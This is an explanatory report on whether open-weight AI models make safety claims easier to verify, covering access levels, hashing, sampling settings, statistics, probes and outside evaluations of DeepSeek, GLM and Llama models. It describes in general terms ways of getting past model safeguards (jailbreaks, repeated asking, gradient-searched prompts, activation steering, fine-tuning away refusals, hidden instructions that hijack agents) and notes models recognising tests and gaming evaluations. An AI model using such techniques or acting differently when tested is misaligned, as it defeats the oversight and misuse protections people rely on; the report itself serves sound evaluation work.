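# Do open model weights make AI safety claims easier to verify, and is open source safer?

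## What is an open-weight model, and what would it mean to verify a safety claim?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, examine it and change it. Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stay on servers controlled by the developer or a hosting company, so outsiders can only send them inputs and read the outputs.

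Both supporters and opponents of publishing model weights appeal to safety. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the second *International AI Safety Report* that publication lets more people study and test a model. That makes it more likely that someone will find harmful flaws. They also warn that users can remove safeguards more easily from an open-weight model, and that nobody can recall the copies once they are released. Supporters of openness often cite open source software as a precedent, arguing that it is more secure because anyone can read its code. By September 2026, scores of businesses had publicly supported open weights, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026). The strength of these arguments depends heavily on what a developer publishes and what it claims about the model.

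### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model is a very long calculation. It converts a text into numbers, combines them with the model's weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The model is a function f(x; w), where x is the input and w is all the weights. The code that runs the calculation is fairly short. Models of the same design differ almost entirely in w, which is large. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) puts the Chinese model Kimi K3 at 2.7 trillion parameters (here, another word for weights) and its competitor DeepSeek V4 at 1.6 trillion.

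Training sets these numbers, which start out random. A computer feeds the model a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the word that came next, and shifts every weight slightly to make that word more probable. It does this over trillions of words. Further rounds on smaller and more carefully chosen material teach the model to follow instructions and to decline some requests. No person writes the weights, and a reader can't tell what a weight is for by looking at it. The Open Source Initiative's *Clarifying Misunderstandings About the Open Source AI Definition* contrasts this with the core of Linux, which people wrote line by line. Developers can read that source code and reliably rebuild the running program from it, whereas even the makers of an AI model struggle to repeat a training run and get the same model.

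Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of new data. It moves the weights from w to a nearby w′, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. A law firm might fine-tune a model to draft contracts, and a university might fine-tune one to work better in a minority language. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse.

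### Degrees of access

The most restricted form of public access to a model is through a chat window or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send inputs to a server and receive outputs. With API access, an outsider chooses x but may not see the result of f(x; w) alone, because the company may filter the model's inputs or outputs. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *Beyond Release* (2025) that an interface can hide such filters and so distort a user's picture of how the model itself performs. The company can also change the model behind the interface.

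Some developers also offer fine-tuning through the API. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a separate copy of the model on its own servers. The customer can use that copy but doesn't receive its weights. Bengio and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. An outsider with this level of access can learn something about how the model responds to further training, within the developer's limits on uploads.

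Published weights come next. Moonshot AI's two-stage launch of Kimi K3 shows what they add. People could use the model from 16 July 2026, but Moonshot promised the weights only for 27 July. Axios noted in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves until then. For those eleven days, the model was as closed to outside checking as its American competitors, although the press already described it as open-weight.

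Being allowed to download a model also doesn't mean being able to run it. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, needs at least eight high-end graphics processors even when compressed to one byte per weight. At early 2025 prices, those processors cost about $200,000, not including the servers. Kimi K3 would need more than six times as much memory at one byte per weight. Researchers can rent the hardware or pay a hosting company, and small models run on a laptop, but many people who can download the largest open-weight models couldn't test them in depth.

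A fully open model is released with its weights, training data, training code and intermediate versions saved during training. Olmo, from the American non-profit institute Ai2, is the usual example. Researchers have inserted new facts into Olmo's training data and then watched the model memorise and forget them, which they could not have done with the weights alone. BLOOM, a model built by the research collaboration BigScience, also came with its data and code, but its licence restricts what people may use it for.

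### What counts as open source AI

Companies commonly call open-weight models "open source", and in most cases the label is wrong by the standard of the body that keeps the definition. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that has maintained the accepted definition of open source software since the 1990s, published a separate definition for AI in 2024. Under it, people must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it and to share it. Those freedoms mean little without the materials needed to exercise them, so the developer must also supply three things:

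- the parameters, which include the weights;
- the complete code used to process the data and to train and run the system;
- "data information", detailed enough that a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system.

The last item is the contentious one. A developer need not release all the training data but must describe all of it, including where it came from and how the developer selected and filtered it. The developer must also list any data that are public or that others can get from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to find them. Data that the developer cannot lawfully share may stay private if the description is complete. The Initiative defends this partly on legal grounds and partly by denying that training data are to a model what source code is to a program. A model can therefore qualify as open source AI even if outsiders have to trust the developer's description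 of some of the data. In this report, "fully open model" is a stricter term that also requires release of the data themselves.

Most developers don't meet even the more lenient requirement. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe the definition asks for. Kimi K3 is typical. Moonshot's press release called it an open-source model, but according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, the company published the weights, a technical report and parts of the software for running the model efficiently. That is generous by industry standards, but it doesn't let outsiders trace the model's behaviour back to its training data.

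### The leading open-weight models in late 2026

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In September, Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, named GLM-5.3 (from the company Z.ai), Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8, and Moonshot has since published Kimi K3.1 Pro. The leading American model is Amazon's Ergo, whose weights were released on 1 December. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag behind closed models by how long ago a closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. On 3 December the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Ergo. The research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight models*, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. Estimates for hacking skills are somewhat longer. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, in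 *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, estimated a lag of four to seven months from tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October Epoch AI estimated six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. All of these estimates count from the day a closed model became public, so open models may be further behind the models that companies hold privately.

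### Four kinds of safety claim

A safety claim is a statement that a model lacks a dangerous ability, refuses harmful requests or behaves as its developer intends. Developers also support these claims with a fourth kind, about how they built the model. Each kind needs different evidence.

"This model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon" is a claim about everything the model could be made to do, with any wording of the question and any tools. For an open-weight model, it must also cover fine-tuned versions. One success refutes the claim, but failed attempts support it only to the extent that the testers tried hard. Testers often don't try as hard as they could. AISI says that its own figures probably understate slightly what open-weight models can do, because its staff made no special effort to draw out their best performance. OpenAI tested gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released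 in August 2025, more rigorously. It fine-tuned them as a malicious user might and reported that even these versions stayed below its threshold for high capability.

"This model refuses 98% of harmful requests" is a claim about safeguards, which are measures against misuse that the developer trains into the model or places around it. The figure depends on which requests the testers sent, what they counted as a refusal and how often they tried. If each attempt at a forbidden question has an independent 2% chance of getting an answer, the chance of at least one answer in n attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which passes one half at the 35th attempt and reaches about 87% at the hundredth. If the model instead always refuses the same 98 questions in a hundred and always answers the other two, repeating a question makes no difference, but the refusal rate is still 98%. In practice, AISI got past DeepSeek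 V4-Pro's occasional refusals of hacking tasks simply by asking a few more times. Outside testers can also compare developers, as when CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it used for reference.

It also matters which safeguard produced the figure. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone with the weights can easily switch off a filter that runs outside the model. A refusal rate measured on a company's own website may therefore be a poor guide to how often the downloaded model refuses.

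A third kind of claim concerns a model's disposition, or what it tends to do. An example is "this model does not deceive its overseers." Tests of ability can't settle this claim, since a model may be capable of deception and never practise it. Tests of behaviour may also miss deception, because it would be most likely to appear when no one is checking. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Good conduct in a test is weaker evidence if the model could recognise the test.

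Finally, there are claims about how the developer made the model, such as "we removed hazardous data before training." The finished model contains only indirect evidence of what the developer did. The documents published alongside models could provide the missing information, but Casper and colleagues find that they often omit how much data the developer filtered out or how much computing the filtering used. Even a true claim of this kind would not establish what the model can do. Several studies have found that filtering greatly reduces what a model knows about biological hazards, while another found one form of it ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suspect that the results depend heavily on the details of the method, which the documents tend to leave out.

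### Reproducing a result and verifying a claim

Reproduction means repeating a published test on the same model to see whether the result holds. Verification means establishing whether the claim is true, using evidence that does not rest on the developer's word. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose a developer publishes its thousand test questions along with the 98% figure. A university group downloads the weights, asks the same questions and also gets 98%. The group has shown that the developer did not invent or miscount its result. But if all thousand questions were blunt requests in English, the group has not learned how the model responds to a user who patiently rephrases them, or to one who writes in Thai.

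AISI acknowledges a gap of this sort in its own work. One of its tests simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines, in 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. Another laboratory with the same weights and simulation could repeat the test and confirm how many steps GLM-5.2 completes, but this would not show how the model would fare against an actively defended network.

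The choice of test can change the result. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, or standard tests. The open models trailed by roughly four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten on those with private questions. One possible explanation is that public questions end up in training data, so scores partly reflect familiarity with the test. Anyone with the weights could reproduce the public scores exactly, but finding the discrepancy required questions that the developers had not seen.

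## What can outsiders check with the weights that they cannot check through an API?

Suppose a developer reports that its model complied with 2% of 500 harmful requests. To reproduce that figure, an outsider needs the same model, request format, settings and scoring rule. Someone who has the weights can control the model, format and settings, but when access is through an API, the company running the server can change any of these without telling anyone.

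### Obtaining the same model

A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents with a standard algorithm. Changing even one weight produces a different string. If the developer publishes the hash, an outsider can download the file, recalculate the hash, and confirm that their copy has the same weights as the developer's.

The outsider also needs to know at what numerical precision the developer ran the weights. Many people quantise a model, storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, which saves memory but slightly changes the calculation. *HindsightBench* (2026), which tests whether models let knowledge of later events leak into decisions set in the past, ran the same Qwen3.6-27B weights at three levels of precision. The 4-bit version gave nearly the same results as the 8-bit reference. The 16-bit version failed a stability check on one of the three measures,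 even though it was the least compressed.

An API user sees a model's name but can't inspect the weights behind it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for unannounced changes by sending the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (each one model on one provider's servers). They recorded the probabilities that each server reported for the first token (a word or piece of a word) of its reply. These probabilities vary from hour to hour, so the researchers counted a change only when the average moved far outside its usual range. In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier cases, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

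That method needs a server that reports probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI providers, did so. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) avoided this requirement by searching for inputs on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, so if a server that used to alternate between the two tokens now always gives one of them, something has changed. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog explained one of these changes, as the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. In most cases, neither method can distinguish a new model from new hardware or software.

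Old model versions also disappear from APIs, while a downloaded model remains available as long as someone keeps a copy. According to OpenAI's documentation, its standard API no longer accepts requests for models the company has shut down. *Deprecation notice*, a post on the company's community forum, listed July 2026 as the shutdown date for several versions dated March 2025. o3 and the original August 2025 version of GPT-5 are due to follow in December 2026, according to Private DevOps' *The change, and the date that matters*. Microsoft's Azure service retires OpenAI models on a separate schedule, so some tests may remain possible there for a while.

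### Matching the prompt and the settings

Before a chat model receives a conversation, a small program called a chat template turns it into one long text, with markers showing who is speaking. The model expects exactly the layout it saw in training. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running open models, shows how much can go wrong at this step. It describes an attempt to reproduce Kimi K2's score on Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, a set of 4,000 requests that test whether the model calls tools, such as a search engine, correctly. Moonshot's own API had produced 1,286 valid tool calls, but the downloaded weights running on vLLM produced 218.

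The weights were fine, but the software had left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the user's message instead of answering it. The software also turned empty messages into stray code and discarded tool calls whose labels had a slightly unexpected format. After Moonshot and the engineer fixed the template, the count rose to about 1,000. A careless tester could have published the first result as a failure of the model. The engineer found the faults by building the input text by hand and comparing it with what vLLM had sent, which nobody can do with a closed API.

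Most of the remaining gap came from software on Moonshot's side. Its server tidies the labels in earlier messages before they reach the model, and a component called the Enforcer stops the model from calling a tool that the user hasn't offered. The official score therefore measures Kimi K2 together with this software, and API users could not have told from the answers how much each contributed.

Sampling settings matter too. The model gives every possible next token *i* a score *zᵢ*, and the program picks one with probability

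P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature. Near zero, the program almost always picks the top token. At higher temperatures it picks unlikely ones more often, so an answer that the model rarely gives, including a harmful one, may appear at one temperature and not at another. A second setting, top-p, drops the least likely tokens and keeps only enough of the others to make up a chosen share of the probability. In Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company traces many odd test results to wrong settings. It responded by fixing the temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 whenever people use its API in thinking mode. This protects ordinary users from mistakes, but anyone who wants to know whether the model's refusals hold up at other temperatures now needs the weights.

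The test software, or harness, can also affect the results. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* compared two harnesses on biology tasks and found that Anthropic's closed model refused more often with one, Pi, on every benchmark. On one benchmark, the refusal rate with Pi was 49.3%.

Two runs can differ even with everything matched. Computers round the result of each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. On a server, the order depends partly on how many other requests the processor is handling at once. The difference usually goes unnoticed, but if two tokens are nearly tied, the rounding can decide which comes out, and the rest of the answer builds on that token. Someone with the weights can fix the hardware and the number of simultaneous requests, or use newer software that makes the result independent of that number. An API user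 can only repeat the question and average the results. Averaging is good practice even with the weights, and Moonshot's published score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, is the mean of 32 attempts.

### Running the questions

An API may never pass a safety test's questions to the model being tested, because they are the ones the company least wants it to answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that smaller AI systems screen requests to Claude Fable 5, and if one of them flags a biology request, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead. When Fable 5 came out, the substitute was an earlier model, Opus 4.8, and the switching complicated independent testing. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI had nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions refused. It published two sets of scores, one counting the substitute's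 answers and the other counting every refusal as a failure. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, published results for a blend of the two models. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long tasks in a test called Agents' Last Exam, and some science questions set off the filter halfway through a task.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch. But the filter comes between safety testers and the model on the very subjects they want to test. They can measure how well the whole service resists misuse, but not what Fable 5 would do if the filter missed something.

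Terms of use are another obstacle. In a 2026 paper on open-weight models, Casper and colleagues note that companies with closed models can check who their customers are, monitor what they send and enforce rules on acceptable use. Testing whether a model complies with harmful requests means sending the kind of request these rules are meant to prevent, so without an agreement, the company can stop the test at any time. An open-weight model's licence may also forbid some uses, but the company cannot cut off access to weights the tester has already downloaded.

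For checking claims about a product, API access is better than the bare weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing, which looks only at inputs and outputs, is the minimum an auditor needs, and that its results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. Someone worried about what teenagers can get out of a chatbot should test the chatbot with its filters, which the bare weights don't include. But the result describes the service on the day of the test, and Chauvin's monitoring suggests that it can go out of date without an announced change.

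### Comparing two scores

Say the outsider has now put 500 harmful requests of the same general kind to the model and found that it complied with 4% of them, against the developer's 2%. That is 20 requests against 10. It looks like a serious discrepancy, but both figures come from samples. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between them would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.02 × 0.98/500 + 0.04 × 0.96/500) ≈ 0.011

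or about 1.1 percentage points. Dividing the observed difference of 2 points by the standard error gives a z-score of about 1.9. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would turn up about 6% of the time. Most researchers would not call that a contradiction. With 2,000 requests on each side and the same percentages, the standard error halves, z rises to about 3.7, and chance alone would produce such a gap about once in 5,000 tries.

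Using identical requests in both runs allows a more precise comparison, because a paired test counts only the requests on which the runs disagree. Suppose the outsider's 20 failures include all ten of the developer's. The runs then disagree on ten requests, all of which fail only in the outsider's run. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, the probability of all ten going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%, so 500 requests are now enough to show a real difference. The gain depends on how much the two sets of failures overlap, and if they had nothing in common, pairing would not help.

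If an outsider tests the same weights with the same requests as the developer, a real gap between their results must come from the format, the settings, the scoring or the developer's report. If the outsider uses new requests, the gap may only mean that those requests were harder. That could still matter a great deal to anyone relying on the 2% figure, but it doesn't show that the developer made a mistake.

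Outsiders can pair their results with the developer's only if the developer publishes its questions and the result for each one, and developers often don't. Moonshot, for example, has released only half of its 4,000 tool-calling requests. Holding questions back keeps them out of training data, but outsiders then have to write their own questions and accept the weaker, unpaired comparison.

### Looking inside the model

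Reproduction is the simplest use of the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of what else testers can do with them. As far as the public knew at the time, outside audits of the leading closed models had relied mainly on questions and answers. The paper sorts tests by the access they need: black-box for inputs and outputs, grey-box for limited internal information such as probabilities, white-box for the weights and anything testers can compute from them, and "outside-the-box" for facts about how the developer built the model. The table applies this scheme to an ordinary API and to published weights today.

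| What the tester wants to do | Ordinary API | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and read the answers | Yes, through any filters | Yes, without them |
| Confirm which model is answering | Only by statistical inference | Yes, with a hash |
| Repeat the test years later | Until the company retires the model | Yes, with a saved copy |
| Read the probabilities of possible next tokens | Sometimes, for the top 5 to 20 | Yes, for all of them |
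| Calculate which inputs would make the model fail | No | Yes |
| Read and change the model's internal activity | No | Yes |
| Fine-tune the model | Sometimes, within the company's limits | Yes |
| Inspect the training data and methods | No | No |

Full probabilities help with rare behaviour. If a model gives a certain forbidden answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. Someone with the weights can give the model the question and the forbidden answer together and read off how likely each token was, given the ones before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of that exact answer:

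P(answer | question) = p(first token | question) × p(second token | question, first token) × …

With the weights, an outsider can calculate how likely a model is to give a particular reply by running it once. But the result covers only one exact wording, and a dangerous answer could be worded in countless ways. The method is most useful for the first few words of a reply, which often show whether the model is going to refuse.

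Weights also let testers search for attacks instead of guessing them. Training relies on gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the output. Gradients can also be computed for the input, which helps testers find changes to a prompt that would make a harmful answer more likely. Casper and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that the resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so human testers would hardly ever think of them. Several of the best attacks then known against GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on an open model and using the resulting prompts on the closed ones. Open weights had therefore already helped both testers of closed models and people who wanted to misuse those models.

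Outsiders with the weights can also examine a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. They can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to look for a particular piece of information in them. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to its users. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model treats conservatives and liberals differently. Even after thousands of even-handed answers, the next one could be biased. But if a probe can't find the user's politics anywhere in the activations, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander.

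This would be strong evidence, but I suspect that auditors will rarely get it. A capable model has to understand what its users tell it, so a probe will usually find information about their politics, but that doesn't show that the model acts on it. If the probe finds nothing, a better probe might still find something. Casper and colleagues themselves call these methods imperfect.

A tester with the weights can remove or strengthen a pattern in the model's activations and see whether the behaviour changes, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. The tester can also attack the model by pushing its activations directly towards a harmful answer. This may expose failures that are very hard to find through inputs, such as backdoors (hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present), because testers don't know the trigger and may not need it if they can alter the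 activations. Casper and colleagues therefore argue that a model which withstands such attacks gives stronger grounds for confidence, though most of the evidence when they wrote came from image models. A failure is a warning but doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because the attack may have pushed it into a state that no real input would produce.

### Fine-tuning as a test

When a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, its weights may or may not contain the information. Testers often can't tell which by asking questions alone. Fine-tuning can help them find out, because a small number of examples is often enough to undo a model's training to refuse. If the examples contain no information about toxins and the model then explains the process correctly, the information must already have been in the weights. If a tester instead trains the model on toxicology papers, the training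 itself may have supplied the information. The result would still be evidence of what a malicious user could achieve, but not of what the original weights contained.

The case for testing models by changing their weights has become stronger since 2024. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which could leave dangerous abilities undetected before release. Fine-tuning can help testers draw out abilities that a model does not show when prompted. In their 2026 paper, Casper and colleagues say that tests which deliberately change the weights are necessary for judging the real risks of open-weight models.

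Outsiders can do some of this testing through companies' own fine-tuning services, which several of the studies used to show that fine-tuning can remove safeguards. But a company can screen the training examples and reject the ones a safety tester most needs. It can also give selected auditors much deeper access without publishing anything, as the 2024 paper recommended for closed models.

Developers of open-weight models have begun to make this argument themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published jointly by Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, lists as one benefit of publishing weights that outsiders can check developers' claims against how their models behave. It also concedes that weights alone don't let anyone repeat the training. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) says that researchers also need the data,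 code and intermediate versions of the model. Z.ai and Ai2 both publish models and have an interest in the argument, which makes the concession in the Z.ai paper more telling.

### When someone else runs the weights

Testers lose many of these advantages if they don't run the model themselves. If they pay a company to host it, they don't need the hardware, but they again don't know what is on the server. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists what a host may do without changing the model's name: compress the weights, fine-tune them, add safety layers, rewrite prompts, change the default settings or send requests to a related model. Some of these changes are innocent, since developers, as the programmer Simon Willison points out, tend to release weights with loose instructions for a single platform and leave others to get them working elsewhere.

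Moonshot built its vendor verifier because users kept reporting that Kimi K2 performed worse on some hosts than on others. In November 2025 it tested how closely hosts of one version matched the official API in when they called a tool. Because the model's answers involve chance, repeated runs of the official API matched each other only 84% on average, so Moonshot accepted anything above 80%. Groq (70%) and Nebius (51%) fell short, while the other hosts passed. Moonshot also measured the share of tool calls in valid form, which ranged from 72% to 100% across hosts.

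A host that scored 72% may be running the published weights faithfully, not a botched or secretly compressed version. vLLM and SGLang, the standard free programs for running open models, scored 76% and 73% on the same test, and the vLLM engineer had traced most of the invalid calls to the missing Enforcer. The hosts at 100% have probably added their own software, as Moonshot advises them to. Moonshot competes with these companies, which is a reason for some caution about its rankings, although anyone can rerun the public half of the test.

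Compression seems to have measurable effects. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) tested OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B on 19 endpoints. The six compressed or "turbo" versions scored on average 5.5 points lower than the other 13 on one mathematics test and 9 points lower on AIME 2025. The paper gives its largest gap as 9.5 points in one place and 12.5 in another, so I would treat these numbers as rough. They are also maths scores, and compression might change refusal rates by more or less. Still, anyone who finds a two-point difference in harmful compliance through a host should first check which version of the model the host was running.

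With published weights, outsiders can test whether a host is serving the model it claims to serve. *DiFR* (2025) describes a way to compare a host's output, token by token, with a trusted copy of the same model. Customers of a closed model have no such copy. In a trial with 2,000 prompts, five hosts of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B differed considerably in how closely they matched the reference, though a mismatch can have a harmless cause, such as a different chat template. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested whether 4-bit compression could be detected from the text of the answers alone. Detection worked with every set of prompts on a model with 4 billion weights, but only with some sets on smaller models.

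### The cost of running the largest models

The surest way to know which model a server is running is to own or rent the server. This costs little for a small model. Moonshot's full check of an installation of Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, or 240 processor-hours. A university group could run the check if it can rent those servers.

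Solaiman and colleagues estimate that buying the processors to run DeepSeek V3 would cost $256,000 at early 2025 prices. Running Llama 3.1 405B at its original 16-bit precision and full input length takes 12 processors, which cost about $300,000. Solaiman and colleagues' rule of thumb is that running a model takes about 20% more memory than storing it. By that rule, Kimi K3, with 2.7 trillion weights at one byte each, needs about 3.2 terabytes. That would take 23 of the processors in their DeepSeek estimate, which would cost roughly $740,000, not including servers and electricity.

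Developers can make their models cheaper to run. Kimi K2 has a trillion weights, but Moonshot designed the Thinking version to run at 4 bits per weight, as NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* explains. By the same rule, it fits on five of those processors. A tester who uses the developer's own compressed version also doesn't have to wonder whether compression changed the result.

Fine-tuning all of Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, according to Solaiman and colleagues, four times what it takes to load the model at 16 bits. In proportion, Kimi K3 would need about 22 terabytes, or more than 150 processors. Other methods need less memory because they leave the original weights unchanged and train a small addition to them, but the resulting model sometimes performs worse. If such a method fails to bring out a dangerous ability, that is weaker evidence that the model lacks it than if full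 fine-tuning had failed.

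## What have outside tests of open-weight models found?

Most outside testers run a copy of the published weights on their own machines, give the model questions or tasks, and count the results. Few have fine-tuned a leading model to see what it could be made to do, and fewer have examined a leading model's internal workings.

### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

On 5 April 2025 Meta published the weights of Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement included a score from LMArena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. LMArena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If model A has the rating R_A and model B has R_B, A should win

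1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

of their meetings, so a model that is 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the time. Maverick's 1417 points put it second, behind a Google model.

People who downloaded Maverick soon complained about its quality. Unlike the version they downloaded, the one on the LMArena leaderboard wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis. Meta had disclosed in small print that the score came from an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, whose weights it had not published. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results for inspection, said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and added the public version to the leaderboard. By 11 April, the public version was in 32nd place, below several models from the year before.

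Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) later reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions on LMArena before the launch. Picking the best-scoring of many versions inflates the score even if nobody cheats. If all 27 had been equally good and each rating had an independent random error, the highest rating would on average have been about two standard errors above the true one.

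This claim was about quality, but a developer could also report a refusal rate measured on a different version from the one it releases. Because Meta had published Maverick's weights, it was clear which model the public would get, and LMArena could test that one. But LMArena only had to send the model questions, so an API serving the public version would have worked just as well. Meta kept the experimental version private, and outsiders know it only from its answers.

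### The US government's tests of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2

In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. It ran the weights on its own servers and compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. CAISI tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, then complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document that a model reads while working for a user. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow the hidden instructions.

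In a *Nature* paper that month, DeepSeek had rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, comparable to a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and higher when combined with the company's own filter. CAISI's results don't settle whether that rating was right, because CAISI used different requests and compared DeepSeek's models with newer American ones. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the evaluation as proof of American dominance, so its choice of comparisons deserves a close look. However, anyone can download the same DeepSeek weights and try a jailbreak on them.

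The centre's later work on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 less clearly favours one side. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the weights and ran an 8-bit version, since Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own users. To check their setup, they first reproduced two of Z.ai's published results, one on graduate-level science questions and one on a mathematics competition. This check was useful because setup affected the scores, which fell by 5–10% on other mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai supplies.

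Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for a similar number of tokens. When CAISI tested the models on a public programming benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. On a private benchmark that CAISI wrote itself, they scored 41.7% and 60.7%, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6.

Whether GLM-5.2 refused to help with hacking depended on how CAISI tested it. The model refused most of 30 requests that CAISI wrote with an openly malicious purpose. It still refused most of them when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which tended to make the answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten longer tasks, in which it had up to 300 turns to build working attack code for a known flaw. A developer who advertised only the first result would be telling the truth but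 could badly mislead customers about the second.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that SaferAI, a non-profit, set in offensive hacking and in biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. CAISI had seen some refusals in biology, but the two groups set different tasks, so both results may be correct.

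GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded in CAISI's simulated office of emails, calendars and documents. When CAISI used a program to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models it tested, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

These comparisons test the bare weights of Chinese models against American products with all their filters on. That is the right comparison for judging what a criminal could easily get. It is much less useful for judging which company trained its model better to refuse, because a filter may have blocked a request that the American model itself would have answered.

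### Safeguards in GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. A specialist they quoted believed no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

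Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 after its release. They report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse", but acknowledged that its abilities could also help people defend their systems.

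Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a position to defend. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) places the report in a public dispute between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favours caution, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models. Anthropic and Nvidia both have a lot of money at stake.

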